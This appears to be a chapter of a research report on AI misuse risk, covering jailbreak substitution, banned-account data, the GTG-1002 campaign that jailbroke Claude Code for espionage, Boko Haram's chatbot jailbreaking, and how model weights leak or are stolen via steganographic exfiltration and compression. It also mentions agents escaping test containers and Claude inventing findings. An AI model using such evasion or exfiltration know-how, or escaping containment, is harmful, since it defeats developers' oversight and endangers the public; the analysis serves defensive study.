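This reasoning assumes that the weaker model is good enough for what the attacker wants to do, which is often untrue of the newest capabilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to take over a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the test measured capability, not robustness. But it suggests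 that someone who wanted an AI to carry out such an attack on its own would gain little from jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol, and that robust safeguards on the Astra models would therefore prevent harm that the older model couldn't cause. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, too little to deter many attackers.

AISI did not test people and models working together, so a skilled hacker might still have succeeded with the older model's help. The simulated network also had no human defenders, and a configuration error made it easier to attack than AISI intended. The gap between the models may therefore be smaller when people use them to attack real companies.

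The weakest model can also differ by domain. Grok 4.5 would have been an easy alternative to Fable 5 for someone seeking help with explosives, but not for someone seeking help with a biological weapon, at least with FAR.AI's attacks and allowing for the judge's errors.

Attackers also have to find a model with weak safeguards and be willing to switch to it. According to FAR.AI's announcement, a refused attacker may give up, settle for something less harmful or attract attention before finding a model that helps. A refusal from a popular chatbot can therefore prevent some harm even when a model with weaker safeguards is available, especially if the user is acting on impulse. A public leaderboard could shorten the search by showing which model has the weakest safeguards, although FAR.AI kept the details of its working attacks out of the publication and shared them with the developers beforehand.

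The weakest-model argument is therefore most convincing for patient, well-informed attackers who want help that many models can give. It is least convincing for a capability that only one or two models have, but other models eventually catch up. AISI notes that the cost of building a model with a given capability has historically fallen quickly, which makes it increasingly hard to ensure that every such model has good safeguards. Strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models give defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer".

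After an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked another company, Gleave estimated that other developers were three to six months behind OpenAI. That could be enough time for a software company to fix a vulnerability, but he noted that some hospitals take more than a year to install security updates.

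## What recorded misuse shows about attackers and adoption

Red-team tests measure how hard a model is to jailbreak, but not how many people try or how much harm they do when they succeed. In the formula for λ, the number of people who try depends on the number of users, U, and the share of them who attack, a. Companies publish rough figures for U, but nobody has a good estimate of a. Much of the evidence on a comes from developers' reports on the accounts they ban.

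### How many people use frontier models

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to OpenAI figures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). It had 300 million two years earlier, so λ would have quadrupled if nothing else had changed. Google's Gemini app has also reached a billion users, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. These totals are not directly comparable because OpenAI counts users by the week and its competitors count them by the month, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out. So ChatGPT's lead is probably larger than these totals suggest.

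App users are also only part of adoption. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports traffic of nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through Google's programming interface, 40% more than three months earlier. One account there might serve a company with millions of customers, or a program that sends requests all day. Neither is much like the single user in the formula, so even U is less certain than it appears from the headline figures.

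### What banned accounts can show

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides the most detailed figures in this section. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network), but their risk scores were higher than average. Attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of their risk score.

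Dividing 832 by the number of Claude users doesn't give the attack rate. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger number of bans because they had enough detail to classify, and nobody knows what fraction of attackers Anthropic caught or what fraction of those left enough detail. With a hypothetical 100 million users, the division gives one attacker per 120,000. If Anthropic caught a tenth of all attackers, and a tenth of those left enough detail, the rate would be one in 1,200.

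The number of accounts may also differ from the number of attackers, because one attacker may open many accounts and a group may share one. Nor does a ban prove that anyone jailbroke the model, since some requests that help an attacker are ordinary enough for the model to answer. The figure of 832 is therefore a minimum for the number of accounts that Anthropic considered malicious, and is weak evidence about a.

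The changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are asking for more help once they are inside a network, but accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score measures how concerning a case is, not whether the attack succeeded.

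Case reports give more information about harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes an extortion operation, a North Korean job fraud and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. Anthropic's next large collection, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. In another, a lone activist took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including some that showed people's political opinions.

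Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled people only a year earlier. That is plausible, but ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and nobody can observe what the same attackers would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic also selected the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical misuse, so their average damage would be a poor estimate of the harm from a typical jailbreak.

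All but one of the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception was an attempt to copy a Fable or Mythos-class model by training another model on its answers. The stronger safeguards on those models may have deterred or stopped attackers. But attackers also had less opportunity, because Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended and only trusted partners had Mythos 5. The absence of recorded cyber misuse is encouraging, but it could reflect robustness, limited exposure or misuse that Anthropic missed.

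### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

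The group got past Claude's refusal training and ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside its own system, which coordinated many copies at once. People chose the targets. Claude then surveyed their networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. The operators stepped in mainly to approve important decisions, such as whether to attack a weakness or which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

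Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, which is a measure of labour, not of how much Claude contributed to the success. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that didn't work, so some of its work was wasted and the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on hacking tools that anyone can download. Claude's main contribution seems to have been speed and scale, which may matter less to a well-funded state group than to a small one that can't hire a team.

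Each request looked legitimate on its own, but Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second, far faster than a person could work. The company spent ten days mapping the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, told the affected organisations and improved its cyber classifiers. Monitoring ended the campaign on Claude, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. A group that worked more slowly might have lasted longer.

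Outsiders have little evidence to check this account against. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other investigators could look for in their own records. It also had reasons to present the case as important, since the story showed that its model was powerful and its monitoring worked. The broad outline is credible, partly because Anthropic was admitting to misuse of its own product. The attribution to China and the 80% to 90% estimate are harder to assess.

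The claim that less experienced groups could do the same was speculative in 2025, because GTG-1002 was well resourced and had built its own software. It now has more support, because Anthropic says in its September 2026 report that criminals and lone individuals have adopted the same way of working, and that anyone can download software that reproduces much of GTG-1002's system.

### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

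Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, and published her study in July 2026. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the former members said both main factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders to use the chatbots and to jailbreak them. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally had no access and passed their questions to commanders or these units.

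Former members said the models helped them design explosives, repair weapons, plan attacks and work out afterwards what had gone wrong. One said the group had learned to send 20 fighters where it had once sent 200. Another described learning to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles, in an interview quoted in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. A model might answer the motorcycle question without a jailbreak, but it should refuse a request about explosives.

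Sources disagree about how much difference this made. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure the improvement or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. But ASIS International quotes a passage crediting the combination of several AI-assisted improvements with enabling complex operations such as coordinated drone attacks. The more cautious reading is safer, because interviews can show that members believed AI helped them but can't separate its effect from that of foreign trainers, new weapons or experience.

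*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that terrorist groups often prefer dependable, low-tech methods to complex AI systems. This can be consistent with Juelich, where former members mostly described using chatbots to help them use guns, bombs and motorcycles more effectively. A chatbot subscription is a much smaller investment than a new weapon. Some former members were open to weapons that could cause mass casualties, but the uses they described were conventional.

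A researcher who had studied the group for almost a decade made this misuse public, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Former members said the companies' systems sometimes refused their requests or blocked their accounts, and that they then moved to another account or asked their trainers for help. A developer might have closed several of these accounts without learning that they belonged to the same organisation.

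The former members spoke from memory and may have had reasons to exaggerate or leave things out. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own work had begun to find. Developers could check the claims against stored conversations if they could identify the user accounts and still had the data.

The evidence is also old by the standards of AI. Most of the use was in 2023 and 2024, with one account reaching into 2025, and the companies say their safeguards have improved a great deal since. ASIS International calls this debatable and cites tests by Tech Against Terrorism in which models refused only 57% of requests drawn from real terrorism cases. That figure does not rank the models, and some of the requests may be harmless by themselves. Still, the study shows that safeguards can fail against a trained group even when they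 stop most individuals.

The case also shows why counting attackers is a poor way to estimate harm. A unit of ten people might use only a few accounts, yet the answers it obtained could reach a whole armed faction. Its members learned from the same trainers, so their attempts were far from independent, and a technique that worked for one member would probably have worked for the others.

### How adoption helps both sides

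A popular model attracts more attackers, and each new business customer is another place where they might steal API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who steal these keys. They can then use the model at the customer's expense and hide behind the customer's name, because their requests appear under it. The activist who targeted the campaign platform ran the operation for a month entirely on stolen keys.

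More users also mean more false alarms. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, staff would have 12,000 innocent accounts to review each week. A service with 12 million weekly users would have 120. Even if the same proportion of flagged accounts were malicious on both services, the larger one would need far more staff or would have to let software make more of the decisions.

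However, heavy use also gives the developer more chances to notice a jailbreak. If monitoring has an independent 1% chance of catching each use of a technique, the chance of catching at least one is about 10% after ten uses, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. One detection may be enough for a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Guru and colleagues likewise used what they learned from banned accounts to update Anthropic's classifiers.

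Wide adoption therefore helps defenders most against techniques that many people use, and much less against someone who uses a private jailbreak ten times and stops. Whether more adoption raises or lowers the overall risk depends on how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak after detecting it, and on how much harm an attacker can do before then.

Attackers can spread their work across several models, so no single company sees all of it. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the relevant information is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and researchers. She proposes a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine it. Small companies would probably gain the most, since they have less traffic of their own to learn from.

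### Whether attackers save their best jailbreaks

Records of misuse can only include jailbreaks that someone has used. The toy model in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests that the best ones may be missing from these records.

The model's formula for the best wait, h/ln 2 − τ, where h is the jailbreak's half-life and τ is the doubling time of model capabilities, comes from comparing two rates. The risk that the jailbreak stops working reduces its expected value by a constant proportion, ln 2/h per month. After a wait of Δ months, better models increase its value by a proportion of 1/(τ + Δ) per month, which shrinks over time because each new unit is added to a larger total. The attacker should act when the two rates are equal. With τ at 4.3 months, the results are:

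| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | Above 99% | The same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

If jailbreaks have a half-life of six months, waiting adds only about a fifth to the expected value, so an attacker who expects the target to improve its defences might reasonably decide not to wait. The case for waiting is strong only if jailbreaks last a year or more.

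Nobody has measured how long jailbreaks last. The post compares them with zero-days, software flaws unknown to the maker, which by one estimate survive for a median of about five years. With a five-year half-life, the formula gives a best wait of almost seven years, by which time the model would have been replaced many times over. Jailbreaks probably have a much shorter half-life, because they have to survive retraining as well as discovery.

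The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that value grows linearly. If value instead doubled every 4.3 months, an attacker should wait indefinitely if the jailbreak's half-life were longer than that, and attack at once if it were shorter. If value levelled off, the attacker would gain less by waiting. Value may also jump when a model first becomes able to complete an attack by itself, in which case the attacker should wait for that model rather than for a set number of months. The post's author accepts that value could grow faster or more slowly than assumed.

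The model also leaves out how rival attackers react to each other. The half-life, h, is meant to include the chance that someone else finds the jailbreak, but the model keeps h fixed and has only one decision-maker. Suppose a jailbreak would have a half-life of 12 months if only the developer's improvements threatened it, and six months if only rivals did. With both threats, the half-life is four months, and the best wait falls from 13 months to about six weeks. If each rival reasons the same way and attacks earlier, the half-life shrinks again, which gives every attacker a reason to attack before the others.

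The model also assumes that attackers plan ahead. Many attackers in the threat reports seem to have taken whatever opportunity they found, and Boko Haram used its techniques as soon as its members learned them. This is only weak evidence against stockpiling, because people who are still waiting don't appear in threat reports. State groups are the most likely exception. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that used Claude to search for software flaws around the clock and kept the working attacks in a private collection. But the group also tried attacks on the same kinds of product against government organisations, so it wasn't simply saving them. The collection also consisted of software exploits rather than jailbreaks.

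There is still no direct evidence that attackers are stockpiling jailbreaks. If they were saving them for a more capable model, some of the jailbreaks that appeared in the weeks after its release should also work on the previous model, where nobody had used them. Even this would only be suggestive, since a new release also prompts many people to start looking for jailbreaks.

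## How unserved models leak

Withholding a model from the public keeps the largest group of potential attackers from querying it, and so from jailbreaking it. But the model's weights are still in storage and on the computers that train and run it, and some people still need to use it.

### Who can reach an unserved model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research institute RAND (2024), lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access through a programming interface, and installation on another organisation's machines. A developer that withholds a model avoids the last two settings but still has to protect the model in the first three. Developers save snapshots of a model as it trains, and each is another copy to protect. Researchers alter the weights in experiments, engineers move them between machines, and many developers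 rent those machines from a cloud provider.

Contractors and outside evaluators usually only need to send queries, so a mistake on their side is more likely to cause an access leak than a weight leak. They can sometimes query models that no customer can. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations during security tests. All three happened in the environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and one of the models involved was internal to Anthropic. Nobody stole a model, but the incidents show that an unserved model can be used outside its developer's own systems.

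No developer appears to have reported a model copying its own weights to outside machines, but the public record is incomplete. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained to Anthropic that it had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers.

The risk of a leak depends on much the same things as the risk of a jailbreak. Capability makes the model a bigger prize. Security takes the place of robustness, since it determines how much time, money and skill an intruder needs. The number of people and systems with access takes the place of adoption. If m people have access, and each has a chance r of becoming a way in during a given month, through dishonesty, carelessness or a stolen password, the expected number of leaks is

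λ = m · r

and the chance of at least one is again 1 − e^(−λ). Suppose r is one in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration. A model that 50 people can use then has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a month and about 6% in a year. If 5,000 people can use it, the chance is 39% in a month and above 99% in a year.

As with jailbreaks, the formula assumes independence, but people who log in through the same system are exposed to the same flaws. It also leaves out intruders who attack the machines directly, a risk that hardly depends on the number of users. Access also varies, so one engineer who can read the weights may be a greater danger than a hundred evaluators who can only send queries.

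### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations, so they could repair their own systems first.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed source. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the source's account.

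The group reportedly got in by using working credentials and guessing the model's online location. The credentials came from a forum member employed by a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group based its guess on Anthropic's naming habits, which it knew from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to a compromised open-source tool. A weakness in one supplier's software therefore helped outsiders find another company's model, which the public had only just heard of.

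The group seems to have used Mythos Preview for harmless tasks. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions building simple websites, and SiliconANGLE adds that the group avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If so, the case exposes a gap in monitoring for dangerous requests. An intruder who makes none looks like any other user, so the developer has to notice that the wrong person is logged in.

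Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's environment. It also said it had found no sign of activity beyond that environment or of any effect on its own systems, as CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* and other outlets reported. The statement neither confirmed that the group had got in, or how, nor addressed the source's claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, which would make the leak considerably worse.

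The inquiry was still under way when Jungco wrote *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, and Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since. The public therefore doesn't know which vendor was involved, how many people used the model or when they lost access.

This was an access leak, so Anthropic could end it once it found how people were getting in. Neither Bloomberg's source nor Anthropic described any theft of weights. But people with access can save the model's answers, and with enough answers they could train an imitation.

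A more serious allegation emerged in June, when Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said the White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter in their talks. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) says the same suspicion was about a jailbreak that Amazon had found, and a group that jailbroke the public Fable 5 would not have needed a leak. On the public evidence, the allegation is too vague to count as a second case.

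Security professionals were mostly unsurprised by the April leak. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, quotes David Lindner of the security company Contrast Security as saying "It was bound to happen". Lindner thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that adding partners would make a leak more likely. This is a small-scale example of the adoption effect. The number of partners kept growing, and by June Mythos Preview had reached about 200 organisations, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. But the reported route ran through a contractor who evaluated models, not through a Glasswing partner, so having fewer partners might not have prevented the leak.

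Lindner also argued that if a random chat group could get in, China must already have done so. Lindner is right that the leak required little skill, but that isn't evidence that China had access.

The model's capability also seems to have played a part. Tim Mackey, of the software security company Black Duck, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos was effectively a challenge to outsiders. Withholding a model may add to its appeal. People who would have paid for access have no legitimate way to try it, and some may look for another way in out of curiosity. Selling the model would remove that motive, but it would do little to deter a state or a competitor that wanted the weights.

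### Attackers and security levels

Stealing weights usually takes more than a borrowed login, but it has happened to leading models, including Meta's LLaMA in 2023. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. Some are routine, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others need physical access or human help, such as bribery, placing an agent among job applicants, or an armed break-in. Most have real precedents, and some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

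The experts rated how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Eight of the 38 were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for attackers with the resources of a state. RAND then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one more class of attacker:

| Level | Operations it should usually stop | Typical attackers |
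|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts and untargeted attacks | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Moderate efforts by professionals | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | Organised crime and insider theft | Criminal groups, disgruntled staff, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber powers | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states |

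Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL2 includes keeping the weights only on servers, not personal devices, and tracking every copy. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. An attacker would also have to get through two independent layers of security to reach the weights. SL4 isolates the machines that store the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them.

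The feasibility ratings are less precise than a numerical scale suggests. Experts agreed much more about ordinary attackers than about states, whose methods often stay secret for years. Each rating also describes a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. An AI developer with better defences should be safer against each operation, but facing many operations raises its overall risk. RAND expects its assessment to underestimate the threat, if anything, because nobody outside the attacking organisations knows all their methods.

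The experts widely agreed that insiders were a significant risk. SL2 is not designed to stop them, and RAND calls them one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. The risk is particularly relevant to unserved models, because nearly everyone who can use one is an insider of some kind.

The levels cover theft of weights but not misuse of legitimate access. A developer could therefore protect its weights against a foreign intelligence agency and still find a chat group using its model through a contractor's login. Anyone judging how well a developer can keep an unserved model to itself needs to consider both risks.

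No leading developer appears to have publicly claimed to meet a particular RAND level in 2026, so outsiders have to judge from incidents, which are a poor guide. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins during testing partly to "a failure of operational security". That failure concerned the containment of models under test, so it is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights.

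AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated news summary that should be read with caution, describes a more relevant incident from October 2026. Outside researchers from a group called Cathedral reportedly used an AI agent to find a way into some of Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached sales, staff and IT data, including internal messages. Anthropic said the researchers had not accessed any weights and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before they reported it.

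If that is accurate, Anthropic may protect its weights better than its office systems, which would be sensible. But the researchers may not have tried to reach the weights. Office data can also help a later intruder, as the Mercor breach showed.

### How size slows a theft

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to copy them out of the developer's network. A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, far more than a list of passwords or a design document, and moving that much data takes time and may attract attention.

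A model's large size does little to protect it from theft unless the developer also limits outgoing data. According to Tom's Hardware, the hackers who broke into Mercor allegedly took about four terabytes of data. A very large model is about that size.

A model with 1.8 trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 3.6 terabytes. A thief could copy it in 48 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer capped outgoing traffic at one terabyte a day, the theft would take 3.6 days using the entire allowance. It would take 36 days if the thief had to hide the data inside normal traffic and could use only a tenth of the allowance.

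Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, work through a more detailed case. Their thief has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests and can read the weights there. The developer inspects everything that leaves, so the thief opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. Hiding data in ordinary-looking content is called steganography. The number of days needed is

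T = (M · c) / (E · N · s)

where M is the size of the model, c is the fraction of that size left after compression, E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2% of 100 million daily users, and a hidden share of one tenth. For the 3.6-terabyte model, these inputs give the following times:

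| What each user receives per day | No compression | Compressed 16-fold | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 7 days | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |

Compression cuts the time needed to steal the model from months to days if the service produces text and images. If the service produces only text, there is much more time to catch the thief, and if it streams video, the model's size gives almost no protection. The inputs are order-of-magnitude guesses, so the differences between rows are more informative than any single figure.

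If the chance of catching the thief each day is p, a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1%, assuming that a careful thief would keep activity low. In the text-and-image case, 16-fold compression raises the chance of success only from 89% to 99%. If p were 2%, compression would raise it from 9% to 86%. Compression therefore helps the thief most when monitoring is good, because poor monitoring would probably have missed the thief anyway. The calculation keeps p fixed, but a thief who worked faster might be easier to spot.

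These figures are for a served model. An unserved model has far fewer users, so its developer can set a much lower cap on outgoing data. Suppose 5,000 staff each receive the same daily text and image, and a thief could hide data in a tenth of everything they received. Stealing the weights would take about 13 years, or about ten months with 16-fold compression. Withholding a model therefore keeps the public from querying it and can also make its weights harder to steal over a network.

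In practice the advantage would be smaller. Staff who run AI agents all day generate far more output than this, and training and research require moving the weights between machines. A network cap also does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage device, a route that Brown and colleagues leave out of their model.

### How far a thief could compress the weights

Developers compress models by storing each parameter in fewer bits, but they need the compressed version to answer questions quickly and well, which limits them to about fourfold compression. A thief can compress the weights much further, because the stolen version doesn't have to work until someone repairs it.

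Brown and colleagues' method divides the weights into small groups and finds a limited set of typical patterns among them. It then replaces each group with the index number of its closest pattern and repeats the process on the remaining errors. After stealing the compressed weights, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the patterns and trains the model briefly to recover lost performance.

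Brown and colleagues compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to an average of 1.15. After a repair that used about 0.01% as much data as the original training, the model scored 54.9% on a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. Random weights given the same repair scored no better than guessing, so the compressed weights must have preserved most of the model's knowledge. Brown and colleagues describe the compression as 16-fold, although 1.15 bits is closer to 14-fold.

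A model with seven billion parameters lost more. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at about sevenfold compression, and to 48.5% at about tenfold. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain the difference. But a thief would have to pay for that training, which costs more for larger models.

The case for worrying about frontier models depends on a different measurement, the numerical error in each compressed weight. Brown and colleagues found that this error tended to be smaller in larger models, and that it stayed very small in a 70-billion-parameter model even at 160-fold compression. But they didn't test how well that model could still answer questions. Their work shows that a developer shouldn't rely on size alone for protection, but it doesn't show that a thief could compress a trillion-parameter model 16-fold and recover nearly all its capability.

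### Output verification and watermarks

Even with a cap on outgoing data, a thief can hide some stolen data in normal traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether that traffic came from the model. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. If the developer fixes the sequence of random numbers, the choice is almost completely determined. A separate, trusted server can then run the model on the same text with the same random numbers and check each token. If a thief changes tokens to carry hidden data, the server will find tokens that the model would have been very unlikely to choose with those random numbers.

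The check has to allow some mismatches, because small rounding differences between computers sometimes change a token. A careful thief could hide a little data in those mismatches. Rinberg and colleagues found that, on a 30-billion-parameter model, less than 0.5% of the output could still carry hidden data, which would slow a theft more than 200-fold. The minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would rise from about one day to more than 200.

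That could be long enough for the developer to find the intruder, or for the stolen model to become obsolete. Checking text also takes much less server time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another.

But compression weakens this defence too. If the thief could first compress the model 16-fold, stealing it would take less than two weeks instead of 200 days. That is still far longer than the hour and a half or so that the compressed weights would take to leave with no check, but the developer would have to respond in days instead of months.

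Rinberg and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 1% in their abstract and 0.01% in their list of contributions. A busy service could probably tolerate only the lower rate. They tested models of up to 30 billion parameters, and the scheme works only if the thief can't also take over the checking server. The scheme inspects only the model's answers, so it wouldn't detect someone copying a backup. It also wouldn't catch a model that revealed its own weights in answers it had generated normally.

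Brown and colleagues tested defences that change the weights. Training a small model to be harder to compress raised the storage a thief would need by only 3% to 10%. Another approach keeps rearranging the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer, though recovering an entire model seemed much harder.

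They were more optimistic about watermarks. The developer makes tiny changes to the weights of each copy to record where and when it was made. This doesn't prevent theft, but if a stolen copy turns up, the developer can tell which data centre or server it came from and close that route. In their test, adding the mark took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it without errors after training the model further. They did not test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.

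## What happens after a model leaks

A watermark may help a developer trace a stolen copy of its weights, but it doesn't limit what the holder can do with them. As in the Heron example, classifiers, bans and monitoring immediately stop applying, while refusal training and any gaps left by filtered training data remain. Some developers publish filters alongside their open-weight models, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running the model can switch them off.

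If the holder publishes the weights, other people can convert them to run on cheaper hardware, train the model to stop refusing requests, and share modified versions. The developer can't recall any of these copies.

Once a model leaks, the chance q that an attempt gets past the safeguards is close to 1 in the formula for λ. Robustness no longer matters much, and the harm depends mainly on what the model can do and how many people can run it.

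### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a model in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous forum. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that copies quickly spread by torrent, a system in which people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

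Within another week, the model could run on ordinary computers. On 10 March, the developer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that stores each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. This shrank the smallest LLaMA to 4 gigabytes and the next smallest to just under 8. Meta had reported that the larger of these outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running it on his laptop the morning after llama.cpp's release. He noted that GPT-3 would have needed several processors costing at least $8,000 each.

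By 13 March, hobbyists had the smallest version running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap miniature computer, and on a phone. A 200-token answer would have taken about half an hour on the Raspberry Pi, at 10 seconds per token, and about an hour and a half on the phone, at 26 seconds per token. Stanford researchers then released Alpaca, a version they had trained to follow instructions.

LLaMA refused few requests even before anyone modified it. In a letter that Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), two US senators complained that LLaMA would write a note in which someone posing as the recipient's son asks for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also asked what Meta had done to track the leaked copies.

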